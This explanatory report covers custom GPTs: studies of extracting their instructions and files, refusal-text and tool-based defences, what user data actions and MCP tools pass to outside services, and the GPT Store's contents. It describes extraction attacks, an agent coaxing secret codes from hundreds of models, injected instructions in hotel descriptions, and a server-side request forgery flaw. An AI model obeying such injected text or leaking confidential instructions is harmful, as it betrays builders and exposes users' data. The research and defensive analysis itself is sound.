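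Refusal text can also fail because it doesn't cover enough. Yu and colleagues wrote instructions that forbade a GPT to share an attached file, then gave four experts ten attempts each to get it. All four succeeded. In some cases they asked about the GPT's instructions, which the refusal text didn't mention, and the GPT treated the file as part of them.

Builders also can't safely borrow text that works elsewhere. Shen and colleagues took three refusal texts from real GPTs and combined each with three sets of ordinary instructions. One text blocked every download on its own but none when combined with any of the three sets. Another worked with only one set. The best text explicitly banned downloading and copying, but with one set it still failed to protect a quarter of the files.

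Wu and colleagues report much better results. They rebuilt some of the GPTs from what they had extracted, added refusal text with examples of common attacks, and repeated their tests. The success rate for extracting instructions fell from 96.3% to zero. Leaks about builder-defined tools fell from 100% to 7.4% when the researchers asked directly, and to 22.2% when they sent the request through another program. However, they designed the refusal text with these attacks in mind and didn't devise new ones to defeat it. The zero is therefore a best case, because a real attacker who met a refusal would try something else.

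Results on newer models are more modest. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave known instructions to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, then measured how closely the extracted text matched them in meaning. A simple order not to reveal the instructions reduced the average match by 6.0%, though it made the match slightly closer for Claude Opus 4.5. A long description of known attacks and how to handle them reduced the average match by 18.4%. It is hard to judge harm from these scores, because a summary can be close in meaning and still lack the details a copier wants. The scores support the earlier finding that specific text helps more than a bare prohibition, but they give no reason to rely on either.

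#### Switching off the code tool

Builders have more control over the code tool. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, switching it off stopped every download of an original file. It also seems to make instructions harder to extract. When Yu and colleagues set their four experts against a GPT with refusal text and the code tool, all four got the instructions. Without the tool, three of them failed and the fourth needed nine attempts. (The paper's summary says that the experts bypassed the defence in every case, but its results include these three failures.)

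Turning off the code tool gives only partial protection. All four experts still got the text of the attached file, because the GPT could read it by other means. Losing the tool matters little for a GPT that drafts letters, but it would ruin one that analyses spreadsheets.

Shen and colleagues also suggest that builders upload about 100,000 tokens of meaningless text, so that the search tool returns that text first and never reaches the real files. They expect the GPT to remain useful because it would ignore the meaningless text. But if the search tool never reaches the real files, the GPT presumably can't consult them when a user needs them.

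#### Filters and outside checks

A filter is separate software that inspects a request before the model receives it, or a reply before the user does. Wei and Xue think that filtering requests by fixed rules could work better than relying on instructions. A user can't talk such a filter into making an exception. But a filter that looks for the exact wording of the instructions would miss a translation or a summary, and a broader one might block a user who innocently asks what the GPT can do.

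Builders of custom GPTs can't install such a filter because OpenAI runs the software around the model. OpenAI could add one, and could also fix several of the leaks without changing the model. Sending less data to the browser would close three of the five routes that Shen and colleagues found. The download restriction failed because of an access control fault, a common type of software error with well-understood fixes.

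The safest option for a builder is to keep the secret away from the model. Ogundoyin and colleagues advise storing sensitive material on an outside server. The teacher's tutor could use an action to send a pupil's answer to a server that holds the answer key and returns only "correct" or "try again". The key would never enter the model's input, so no request could extract it, although a pupil could still submit guesses. But someone would have to write and run that server, and many people choose custom GPTs because they don't need to program.

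### Evidence from 2026 models

Published tests of custom GPTs on 2026 models are hard to find, so the best evidence on custom GPTs still comes from tests on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Tests of models outside ChatGPT give some idea of whether newer models still leak confidential material.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested the 363 text models that the access service OpenRouter offered in October 2026. They gave each model a random 16-character code and a firm order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, and the other 17 were unavailable or otherwise unsuitable. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, most often French.

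The models ranged from leading companies' products to small ones made for role play, and some were old, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how the models in ChatGPT would perform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among those that revealed the code. A model counted as failing if it revealed the code once, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would fail. A model might also be less likely to reveal a recognisable password than a meaningless code. The agent didn't get the code from 50 of the models, but methods it didn't try might have worked.

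Zheng and colleagues report extracting instructions from all 41 models they tested, but for most of these models they had no original to check against, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated answers agreed with one another. They classified 68% of the results as containing only basic facts about the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. The evidence is stronger for Grok 4.1 Fast because its developer, xAI, had published its instructions. The extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the published one.

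### How much secrecy matters

Leaked instructions make copying easy, as the cloned GPTs in Wei and Xue's test show, but it is harder to measure how much copying happens. Among the 10,000 GPTs in their sample, they found 12 pairs from different builders with nearly identical instructions, and ten of those pairs were no longer available. Twelve is a small number, but a sample this size would miss most copies in a store of millions, and a careful copier would reword the text. How much a builder loses also varies, because some of the instructions were only a few characters long, while others represented real expertise.

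Extraction can also make another attack easier. Instructions often specify when an assistant should refuse and what exceptions it should make, and Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the exceptions can write a request to fit one.

Leaked files can do more damage, often to people other than the builder. Shen and colleagues examined 566 of the PDFs they had downloaded and judged that 163 of them, or 28.8%, infringed copyright. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal documents from a listed company, and training material for certification exams that cost more than $2,000. The builders who uploaded the books had probably done wrong, and the leaks both revealed the infringement and made it worse. A leaked staff file or medical record would harm the person it described without revealing any such wrongdoing.

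Passwords and access keys are the clearest example of what builders should keep out of a GPT's instructions. Serpa and colleagues note that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, tells developers never to put them in a system prompt and says the prompt "should not be considered a secret". A builder who needs a key for an action should enter it in the action's authentication settings instead.

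OWASP's advice is sound even for builders who would prefer secrecy. The tests above suggest that a GPT won't stay safe for long if its safety depends on nobody reading its instructions. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections that hold the extracted instructions of more than 30 AI products.

Some people would welcome readable instructions because they let users check what an assistant is doing. The builder writes the public description and may leave things out. Tao and colleagues built GPTs that secretly added words to a user's web search or slipped a sentence into a document they were supposed to correct. Anyone who read the instructions would have spotted this. Wei and Xue compared instructions with the data that GPTs' actions requested and found eight real GPTs that collected personal details they didn't need, mostly email addresses.

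Builders sometimes have good reasons to keep text private. A quiz doesn't work if players can read the answers, and a GPT that trainees use to practise negotiation may need to withhold its position at the start. Requiring builders to publish everything would prevent them from making such assistants, or push them to run outside servers.

Extraction is a poor way to inspect an assistant because it favours users who know the tricks, and the text it produces can be invented or deliberately false. The refusal text that worked well for Wu and colleagues includes an instruction to answer extraction attempts with dummy instructions. OpenAI holds the real configuration and could show it to users directly. If a builder had good reason to keep part of it private, OpenAI could still disclose what the GPT is instructed to collect and whose products it is instructed to recommend.

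## How assistants call outside services and where user data goes

The details an outside service requests and what the model supplies determine how much of a conversation reaches that service through an action or an app.

Suppose a small travel company builds a GPT that finds and books hotel rooms, and connects it to the company's own booking service through an action. A user writes, "My wife Ana and I want three nights in Lisbon from 12 March, under €150 a night. I'm on dialysis, so we need to be near a hospital."

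### One request, step by step

The company first has to describe its service in an OpenAPI schema, a standard format that software can read. Its schema lists two operations, searching for rooms and booking them. The search has fields for the city, arrival date, number of nights, number of guests and maximum price, plus a free-text field called "special requirements". The company can also describe each operation in up to 300 characters and each field in up to 700, according to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*. The model reads these descriptions, so they can steer it much as instructions do. OpenAI asks builders not to use them to push a service on people who haven't asked for it, for instance by having the model suggest a to-do list service whenever a user mentions a task.

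After receiving the user's message, the model decides whether an operation would help and writes the input for it. It infers that Lisbon belongs in the "city" field from the field's name and description, not from a fixed rule, and it can fill in details that the user never typed. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT Actions*, a user asks what to pack for a weekend in Washington DC. The model sends the city's latitude and longitude to the US government's weather service, uses the reply to request a forecast, and then writes a packing list. The weather service receives the location but not the question about packing.

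The travel company would receive rather more.

| Information | In the search request? | In the booking request? |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, the dates and the number of guests | Yes | Yes |
| The €150 limit | Yes | No |
| Dialysis and the need for a hospital | Probably, under "special requirements" | Probably, if the booking has the same field |
| Ana's name | Probably not, because no field asks for it | Yes, if the hotel wants every guest's name |
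| The user's name and email address | No | Yes, once the user has supplied them |
| The rest of the conversation | No | No |
| Identifiers that ChatGPT attaches | Yes | Yes |

ChatGPT sends the user's mention of dialysis to the company only because the company included a "special requirements" field. The company would have learned much less from a yes-or-no field for hotels near a hospital. It could have learned more by including a field for the user's full message, which the model would probably have filled in. A request can hold almost 100,000 characters, enough for a long conversation.

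The authentication method affects privacy too. If the company uses a secret key, every user's request arrives with the same key, which identifies the GPT but not the user. If it uses OAuth, a standard way of signing in to one service from another, the user logs in to an account with the company, which can then add the request to what it already knows about that customer.

Even without a sign-in, requests carry some identifiers. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Is 'openai-ephemeral-user-id' unique per Custom GPT?*, a builder reported that requests included a temporary user ID, which stayed the same across one person's chats with a GPT but changed when that person used another GPT. A builder in another thread, *Openai-subdivision-1-iso-code is missing for actions*, also saw a conversation ID. The travel company could probably use these IDs to link several searches by one person without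 knowing who that person was.

Once the user has given any approval that ChatGPT asks for, OpenAI's servers send the request to the outside company's service, which has 45 seconds to reply. OpenAI recommends that services return raw data, such as a list of hotels and prices, and let the model write the answer the user sees. The outside company may now have a record that someone on dialysis plans to be in Lisbon in March, and deleting the chat in ChatGPT won't necessarily delete that record.

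### What the user approves

The builder has some control over when ChatGPT asks for approval, because a setting in the schema can mark an operation as "consequential" or not. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room. ChatGPT must ask the user every time before it runs a consequential operation. If the operation is marked as not consequential, the user also gets an "always allow" button. If the builder leaves the setting out, ChatGPT treats GET requests, which normally fetch information, as not consequential and all other requests as consequential.

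These rules protect the user from an unwanted booking better than from an unwanted disclosure. The hotel search only fetches information, so by default its prompt includes the "always allow" button, but this search also first discloses the dialysis to the company. A user who clicked the button last month while looking for a beach hotel would presumably see no prompt this time.

Builders also have a reason to choose the weaker setting, since repeated prompts annoy people. In the forum thread *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a builder complained of having to confirm every time the GPT tried to send data. Another replied that marking the operation as not consequential stopped the prompts, even for a type of request that normally sends data. Someone else called this a "game changer". These builders may have meant no harm, but the setting lets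 any builder relax a check that exists partly to protect users from builders.

OpenAI doesn't audit what outside services do with user data, so it advises people to use only GPTs whose services they trust. Its main requirement for builders is that any public GPT with actions include a valid link to a privacy policy.

### What the services collected and disclosed

The largest study of this data collection is *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), by a different Wu team from the one that tested GPTs for security flaws. It first appeared in August 2024 as *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, with Evin Jaff as lead author, and the later version was presented at a conference in October 2025. In May 2024 the researchers collected about 119,000 GPTs, mostly through outside directories, and found 4,592 different actions. They used a language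 model to sort every field into one of 145 types of data based on its description.

The study did not monitor live traffic, so it shows what data actions requested, not what users sent. A field may stay empty, and a vague one may receive far more than its description suggests, as "special requirements" does in the travel example. In manual checks, the sorting was correct about 92% of the time.

Only 4.6% of the GPTs had an action. About 83% of the actions belonged to someone other than the GPT's vendor, so the user was usually dealing with both an unfamiliar builder and an unfamiliar service. Half of the actions asked for at least five types of data, and a fifth asked for ten or more. Among the GPTs with actions, 46.5% had one that collected search queries, 6.5% one that collected email addresses, and 2.3% one that collected GPS coordinates.

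Of the GPTs with actions, 9.1% had one that collected security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Most of these credentials were API keys, the codes that give software access to a service. Passwords were rarer, at 0.7%, but one task-management GPT asked for users' names and raw passwords and told them it needed these for OAuth, which is designed to let users grant access without sharing their passwords.

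An advertising service called AdIntelli appeared in 3.5% of the GPTs with actions and collected the GPT's name, its description and keywords about the conversation. In a recipe GPT, the recipe action received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising action received the whole query, including health details. Both actions drew on the same conversation because OpenAI didn't isolate a GPT's actions from one another. About 9% of the GPTs with actions had more than one.

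Wu and colleagues warn that a service present in many GPTs could track people across them. The temporary user IDs would make this harder if they differ between GPTs, as the builder on the forum found. But a service that also collected email addresses could use those to track people instead.

Carelessness explains some of the data collection. Nearly 2% of the GPTs with actions included an action called OpenAI Profile, which OpenAI's editor offered as an example. The researchers suspect many builders added it by accident. The action probably did little harm, but a builder who doesn't notice an entire action is unlikely to have thought carefully about its fields.

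The researchers then compared the data the actions collected with their privacy policies. They could download a policy for 94% of actions, but many were useless. Of the policies that appeared at least four times, about a third belonged to another service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. A few builders had linked to OpenAI's own policy. The researchers couldn't open a policy for one GPT that sent users' X-rays to an outside server.

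The study's best-known result is that only 5.8% of actions clearly disclosed their data collection. Fully specific policies may have been even rarer, because the detailed results count vague disclosures as well as clear ones. But the true share could also be higher, because the model that compared the policies with the fields made mistakes, and one false inconsistency is enough to exclude an action from the 5.8%. In a manual check, about 13% of the inconsistencies the model reported were false. For example, it sometimes treated search queries as undisclosed when a policy covered "all user input". A more reliable result is that almost half of the actions disclosed, clearly or vaguely, more than half of the data they collected. Even so, a conscientious user could not have learned about much of the data collection by reading the policies.

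*Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 GPTs with the most conversations and found that 91 (18%) used outside services, compared with 4.6% in the larger and earlier sample. Popular GPTs may therefore be more likely to send data to outside services. Users could see a list of the services, with links to their privacy policies, but only by opening a menu and choosing "Privacy settings".

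The 91 GPTs used 109 domains, and 92 of these had an accessible privacy policy. Yan and colleagues list the failures as nine broken links, five links to a company's home page, two timeouts and two server errors. One of the broken links was a placeholder address that nobody had replaced. The 18 failures and 92 accessible policies add up to 110, one more than the number of domains, so one of the counts must be wrong. They also refer once to 109 GPTs, although their breakdown shows that 109 is the number of domains. Neither error matters much, since about five in six policies opened either way. OpenAI could have caught most of the failures by opening the links, although that wouldn't have shown whether the policies were true.

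### Hostile replies and a forged request

The data a service returns can also create risks. The travel company's service returns hotel descriptions, which the hotels may have written themselves. A dishonest hotel could, without the travel company's knowledge, add a line telling AI systems to recommend it above its rivals or to include the user's personal details in the next request. Such text has no authority under the Model Spec, but models sometimes follow it.

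How much damage malicious text can do depends on what else the assistant can reach. Simon Willison, the developer who built one of the early 2023 plugins, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The project behind the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a tool that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code. The protocol makes such combinations easy because people often use tools from several servers in one session.

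The travel GPT has one action and no access to the user's memories or earlier chats, so a hostile hotel could reach little beyond the current conversation. An ordinary ChatGPT session with plugins for email, files and travel could have all three parts of the trifecta, even if each plugin would be reasonably safe alone.

Besides training the model to rank instructions, OpenAI blocks links to untrusted destinations, asks the user to approve consequential actions, and monitors for unusual activity, according to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026). OpenAI still expects some attacks to get through, and its *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to check every input, even when the model supplied it. The travel company, for example, shouldn't treat a booking request as proof that the user wanted the room.

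In November 2025 the security engineer Jacob Krut disclosed a flaw he had found while building a custom GPT, one that put OpenAI itself at risk. OpenAI's servers send each action's requests to an address that the builder supplies, and OpenAI wasn't checking those addresses properly. An attacker could therefore make OpenAI's servers contact systems that the attacker couldn't reach directly, a technique called server-side request forgery.

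Krut used the flaw to reach an internal service on Azure, the Microsoft cloud platform OpenAI was using. That service issues access tokens, which work like temporary passwords for software. According to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, a token could have given Krut access to the cloud infrastructure underneath ChatGPT. Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's reward programme, and OpenAI rated it high severity and quickly patched it. *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) also reports the patch. SecurityWeek mentions no misuse by anyone else.

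Programmers have known about this kind of flaw for years, and a platform can prevent it by checking and restricting the addresses its servers will contact. Hostile text has no equivalent fix, because an assistant has to use the text it might appear in, such as a hotel description when recommending a hotel.

### From actions to apps and MCP tools

Actions don't carry over when a builder migrates a GPT to a 2026 plugin, so the travel company has to set up a replacement and test it. The company would probably run an MCP server, which offers tools to ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's *MCP server* describes much the same steps as for an action, except that ChatGPT gets the list of tools from the server instead of the GPT's configuration.

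OpenAI promises that an app receives only the information in the request that ChatGPT makes to it. But ChatGPT may attach details beyond the fields the model fills in. OpenAI's *Reference* lists several, including the user's language, browser, approximate location, and anonymised IDs for the user and the conversation. In the forum thread *_meta field now missing from tools/call POST request from openai*, a developer posted a sample with a city, region, time zone and coordinates. The travel company might receive the user's approximate location along with a search for Lisbon.

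Memory is a bigger change. GPTs don't use it, but according to the whitepaper, ChatGPT's memory can help it decide when to use an app and what to put in the request. Apps don't get access to the memories themselves. But if a user mentioned dialysis to ChatGPT last spring, a hotel search could in principle take it into account now, even if the user doesn't mention it again. The user might want this or be surprised by it.

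OpenAI says that ChatGPT requires confirmation before an app changes anything in an outside system. In managed workspaces, administrators can choose how often users have to confirm. The strictest option requires confirmation for every read and write, while the loosest allows broader use subject to OpenAI's other protections. It isn't clear how the loosest option fits with OpenAI's statement that every change requires confirmation.

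### Labels on tools

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to give every MCP tool three labels, each set to true or false. A read-only tool looks something up or calculates something without changing anything. A destructive tool may delete, overwrite or cancel something, or do something irreversible. An open-world tool deals with the public internet or other open-ended sources, as opposed to a limited account or catalogue. The travel company might label its tools like this:

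| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company's hotels | True | False | False |
| Search the web for reviews | True | False | True |
| Save a hotel to a wish list | False | False | False |
| Cancel a booking | False | True | False |

The "consequential" setting in a GPT's action gives ChatGPT only one piece of information, and builders can leave it out. The new labels are compulsory and more informative, but they still reveal little about privacy. For example, a hotel search counts as read-only because it changes nothing, even though it may send a detail about the user's health to the company that runs it, and the company may keep that detail.

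The Model Context Protocol calls the labels hints because the developer writes them. Under its specification, applications such as ChatGPT should not trust the labels unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. While the labels were being designed, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use information it couldn't trust.

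One use of the labels is to help honest developers. If the travel company correctly labels its cancellation tool as destructive, ChatGPT can warn the user at the right moment. OpenAI's *Reference* limits the labels to influencing how ChatGPT presents a call to the user, so the server must still check whether the user may cancel the booking.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* reported that ChatGPT's developer mode, a setting for testing MCP tools, treated tools labeled read-only as read-only and, by default, required users to confirm calls to all others. A tool falsely labeled read-only could therefore run without giving the user a chance to object.

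Labels are more believable when they go against the developer's interests. A company has little to gain by falsely labeling a tool destructive, since this only brings more warnings, but it might be tempted to label a tool read-only to avoid them. A platform can therefore accept the cautious labels and focus on checking the reassuring ones. Under the protocol's similarly cautious defaults, applications should assume that an unlabeled tool can change things, may be destructive, and interacts with the outside world.

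Honest labelling mistakes are also common. In mid-2026 OpenAI told developers that incorrect or missing labels were a common cause of rejection, and required them to explain how each label matched the tool's behaviour. It has since dropped that requirement and relies on an automated review, which developers can appeal. This saves developers some work, but OpenAI no longer gets a written statement that it could use against a developer who lied.

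A platform could also use labels to prevent dangerous combinations of tools, by blocking open-world tools once a session has touched private data, or at least asking the user first. In the travel example, ChatGPT might read a confirmation email and then pause before passing anything from it to a web search. The project behind the protocol thinks such rules can work despite some wrong labels if the platform also uses other evidence. For a firm guarantee that a tool can't leak data, it recommends network controls or a sandbox, which don't depend on the developer's honesty.

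### Limits on what plugins may collect

The plugin guidelines also restrict what a tool may request. Each input must relate to the tool's purpose, and developers may not add fields "just in case". A tool may not request the full conversation, and its server must not try to reconstruct it. The tool may request a short statement of what the user wants if this clearly improves the result. The company could keep its fields for dates and prices, but a field for the user's full message would be hard to justify.

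OpenAI also tells developers to rely on the approximate location that ChatGPT supplies, and not to ask for precise locations or include fields for a city or coordinates. This presumably applies only to the user's own location, since a rule that also covered destinations would prevent users from searching for a hotel in Lisbon.

Plugins may not collect payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers, or passwords and other credentials. They may collect other legally sensitive data only when the function strictly requires it, the user has given valid consent, and the plugin prominently discloses the collection. The travel company would have to reconsider its "special requirements" field, which invites people to describe their health. It also couldn't ask for a passport number in ChatGPT, although some hotels need one.

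Users would normally have to pay on the company's own website. OpenAI currently limits sales through plugins to physical goods, and it's unclear whether a plugin could sell a hotel room. A plugin may therefore be able to start but not complete a hotel booking, which was OpenAI's example of a consequential GPT action.

Plugins also face stricter rules on advertising and privacy policies. OpenAI had relaxed its restrictions on advertising in GPTs, according to Wu and colleagues, but it bans adverts in plugins. A plugin's privacy policy must cover what personal data the developer collects and why, who receives it, how long the developer keeps it, and what control users have. Users can read the policy before installing the plugin.

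A ban alone won't stop a developer from collecting data, as the GPTs that asked for passwords showed. But some of these rules are fairly easy to check. A request for a passport number or a full transcript appears in the tool's list of inputs, so a reviewer can find it before anyone uses the plugin. OpenAI can't see what happens on the developer's server. If the travel company promises to delete searches after 30 days but keeps them for years, a reviewer can't find that out from the tool's description.

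## What the GPT Store offered, and how it ended

Users have to find the travel company's GPT before it can search for a hotel or collect any information about them. For the first two months after GPTs launched, people found them through links and unofficial directories. OpenAI then opened the GPT Store, which is due to close less than three years after it opened.

### The store at its opening

The store first opened to subscribers including those on Plus and Team, a plan for small groups that OpenAI introduced the same day. OpenAI's announcement also lists Enterprise customers among the first users, but says further down that they would get the store "soon". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Launches the GPT Store, a Marketplace for AI Tools* (2024) blames the store's delay from November to January on the sudden firing and rehiring of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

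Some builders were unhappy that free users couldn't open their GPTs. In the forum thread *Did everyone realize the users would have to be plus members?*, one participant objected that ordinary people would have to pay OpenAI to use something another person had made. Another pointed out that the Team and Enterprise plans would bring in many people who weren't enthusiasts. OpenAI removed the restriction in May 2024.

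Visitors to the store could browse by category or look at a leaderboard of popular and trending GPTs. OpenAI also featured some GPTs. The first included a hiking trail guide from AllTrails, a research assistant from Consensus that searched 200 million academic papers, and Khan Academy's Code Tutor for people learning to program. Most of the featured GPTs came from organisations with established products, so they were hardly typical of what outsiders had built.

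Team customers also had a private section for GPTs that colleagues had published in their workspace. OpenAI promised Enterprise customers more control, including over which outside GPTs their staff could use.

Listing a GPT in the store took little work. A builder had to save it for "Everyone" and verify a builder profile with a name or website. The GPT also had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and brand guidelines, and OpenAI set up a review system to check this. GPTs shared only by link stayed out of the store, so the 3 million GPTs that OpenAI announced at the opening included many that were never listed.

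### The size of the catalogue

OpenAI didn't publish a full list of the store's contents, so researchers turned to outside directories, which collected GPTs by searching the web and taking submissions. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight of these directories on 28 March 2024. Their claimed totals ranged from 10,000 to 798,000 GPTs. These totals may be too high, since one directory advertised 507,000 GPTs but had only 323,000 in its categories. Even the largest total was little more than a quarter of OpenAI's 3 million. Su and colleagues suggest that many of the rest were private.

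The longest study of the catalogue is *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers published a first version in February 2024, then extended it to cover ten months, following OpenAI's store and two outside directories, GPTStore.AI and GPTs Hunter. The number of GPTs and builders in both directories grew quickly from January to May 2024 and then levelled off, although use continued to rise. Only 25% of the GPTs had ever been updated.

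Zhang and colleagues conclude that builders lost interest within about five months. That is probably right, but a directory can also stop growing because it has become worse at finding new entries. Growth levelled off at about the time OpenAI gave free users access, so a much larger potential audience doesn't seem to have prompted a second wave of building.

### What the store contained

Su and colleagues also counted GPTs in the official store's seven named categories and found 16,922. Given the size of the directories, this must be a small part of the public total, but it gives some idea of the mix. They then looked at the 500 most-used GPTs on each day from 9 to 15 March 2024. The table compares the two groups.

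| Category | GPTs counted | Average number in the top 500 | Average conversations per top-500 GPT | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 3,570 | 48 | 29,255 | 3.92 |
| Education | 3,547 | 70 | 20,890 | 4.15 |
| Productivity | 2,978 | 97 | 68,698 | 3.90 |
| Research and analysis | 2,376 | 67 | 89,648 | 3.92 |
| Writing | 1,802 | 61 | 66,466 | 4.11 |
| Programming | 1,558 | 57 | 51,167 | 4.19 |
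| DALL·E (image-making) | 1,091 | 56 | 128,304 | 3.61 |

Builders and users wanted different things. Lifestyle and education had the most GPTs, but the popular ones in those categories had far fewer conversations than popular image-generating GPTs, which also had the lowest ratings. Su and colleagues interpret the high figures for image and research GPTs as a sign of longer exchanges. But the store's public figure counted conversations, not their length, so popularity is the simpler explanation.

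They criticise the categories. "DALL·E" was the name of OpenAI's image generator, so a newcomer couldn't tell from it what the GPTs in that category did. Finance, travel and health had no categories, so a user looking for the travel company's hotel finder would have had to guess where it was. Many descriptions were too short or vague to help, and a few exaggerated or misstated what the GPT could do.

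The outside directories used finer categories. GPTStore.AI had 48 in March 2024, some of which overlapped, such as "Fitness Coaching" and "Health & Wellness". The largest directory, GPTs App, had 27 but left 72% of its GPTs unsorted.

### Which GPTs people used

Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily interactions, while more than 80% of GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations. More than 80% also had no ratings.

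The design of the store probably contributed to this. According to Zhang and colleagues, each of the seven categories displayed only its top 16 GPTs, for a total of at most 112, and a search returned at most ten. People could find any other GPT only through a matching search or a link from outside the store. At the launch, Gizmodo reported fears that OpenAI would become a gatekeeper, as Apple and Google had with their app stores. Displaying so few GPTs gave OpenAI much of a gatekeeper's power, even if it let nearly all of them into the store.

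Good ratings don't seem to have led to much more use. Su and colleagues took the 1,000 most used GPTs in each category, kept those with more than ten ratings, and found correlations between −0.15 and 0.07 for number of conversations and average rating. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated. Conversations were more closely related to the number of ratings (0.33 to 0.71), as expected, because a GPT with more users has more people who might rate it.

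Zhang and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.56, between conversations and ratings, and an almost perfect one, 0.96, between a GPT's rating and how many people had rated it. This is probably because they counted unrated GPTs as scoring zero. The rating would then mostly measure whether anyone had rated the GPT, so the figures from Su and colleagues are a better guide to whether users favoured well-rated GPTs.

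Popular GPTs had more recent updates. Su and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

update ratio = time since the last update ÷ time since creation

A GPT that is 100 days old and was last updated 25 days ago scores 0.25, and one its builder has never updated scores 1. Across the categories, the 100 most used GPTs averaged between 0.25 and 0.55. Random samples averaged between 0.63 and 0.77, and GPTs with fewer than 20 conversations between 0.83 and 0.96. Su and colleagues conclude that frequent updates are crucial for keeping users. But popularity could just as easily lead to frequent updates, since a builder with thousands of users has more reason to keep working on a GPT than a builder with five.

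The top of the ranking also changed quickly. Zhang and colleagues recorded the 500 most popular GPTs every week from March 2024. After nine weeks, 317 had appeared on every list, and after 21 weeks only 196 had. Because use is concentrated, a platform with limited staff could cover most conversations by closely monitoring a few thousand GPTs. But it would have to update the list constantly, and a GPT with 50 users can still do those users serious harm.

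### Copied and look-alike listings

People had begun copying GPTs before the store opened, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's head of developer relations, Logan Kilpatrick, advised builders not to put anything in a GPT that they didn't want users to know. This was sensible for secrets, but it didn't help builders whose whole product was a well-written set of instructions.

To see how common look-alikes were, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that searched the official store for the names and descriptions of the 10,000 most popular GPTs. They found 135 that shared both name and description with one other listing, and 21 that shared both with two others. When they also counted listings with the same name and a nearly identical description, the total rose to more than 700, or about 7%.

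Users searching for one of these GPTs would have had trouble telling it from its double. The search results showed little besides the name, description and number of conversations, and in over three-quarters of cases the conversation counts differed by less than 100. OpenAI had introduced star ratings in March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues suggest showing them in the search results. This would have helped only a little, since most GPTs had no ratings.

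Similar listings aren't necessarily copies, so the researchers also compared the GPTs' instructions. They had extracted instructions from 6,920 of the 7,706 popular GPTs that were still public, a success rate of nearly 90%, which is in line with other extraction tests. Comparing the texts with embeddings, they found that 91 GPTs (1.2% of the 7,706) had a close match elsewhere in the group and 45 (0.6%) had a very close one.

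These matching GPTs all had different names. Some came from one builder who had published several versions of the same GPT, such as a translator into English and another into Chinese. Others came from different builders, and the researchers infer that some of these were copies meant to attract users.

The most popular GPTs provided some stronger evidence. On 20 March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in one category had identical instructions. In an average week, 14 of the top 500 had a near-identical match. But about half of those had refused to reveal their instructions, so the researchers were comparing their refusals instead. Also on 20 March, for instance, 17 GPTs gave the same one-line reply. Their builders had probably copied the same protective text, which is not the same as stealing an assistant.

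Zhang and colleagues call the plagiarism "significant", but their results support a narrower conclusion, that look-alike names and descriptions were common enough to confuse users while matching instructions were rare among popular GPTs. Copies may have been more common among unpopular GPTs, which they didn't compare. They also didn't measure spam, such as one person publishing large numbers of worthless listings. Counting duplicates is a poor way to measure it because a spammer can easily vary the wording.

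### What builders were promised

Builders supplied the store's GPTs without pay, but OpenAI had said it would start a revenue programme in the first quarter of 2024. Payments would go first to builders in the United States and would depend on how much people used their GPTs. OpenAI said it would explain the criteria later.

Revenue sharing did start on a small scale. *Openai custom gpt store available free subscribers*, a May 2024 news report from techyes, dates the first tests to March. In *GPT Builder to be removed from Copilot Pro in July*, a 2024 forum thread about Microsoft's plan to drop its own tool for building GPTs, one participant had heard that OpenAI was working on payments with "a few select people" and took this as a sign that OpenAI would keep custom GPTs.

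It is hard to find any public evidence that the test grew into the programme OpenAI had described, or any announcement that it had ended. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to October 2024, still recommended that stores offer builders financial incentives, which suggests that most builders were not already receiving money.

Most builders would have earned very little even from a full programme. If OpenAI had paid builders in proportion to use, about 90% of the money would have gone to 1% of GPTs, and a builder with fewer than 100 conversations could have expected almost nothing. Payment by engagement would also have favoured image-making GPTs, which had the most conversations and the worst ratings. It might have encouraged builders to keep people chatting after they had what they came for. Advertising was another possible source of income, and some GPTs already used the ad service AdIntelli.

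Chris Frantz, who founded the email company Loops and had a GPT in the store at its launch, told Gizmodo that a catalogue alone wouldn't show enough commitment from OpenAI. He wanted new features, easier sharing and revenue for builders. Free access in May 2024 gave builders a larger audience, but without general payments they had little financial reason to maintain their GPTs. That may help explain why three-quarters of GPTs were never updated.

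### The closure, step by step

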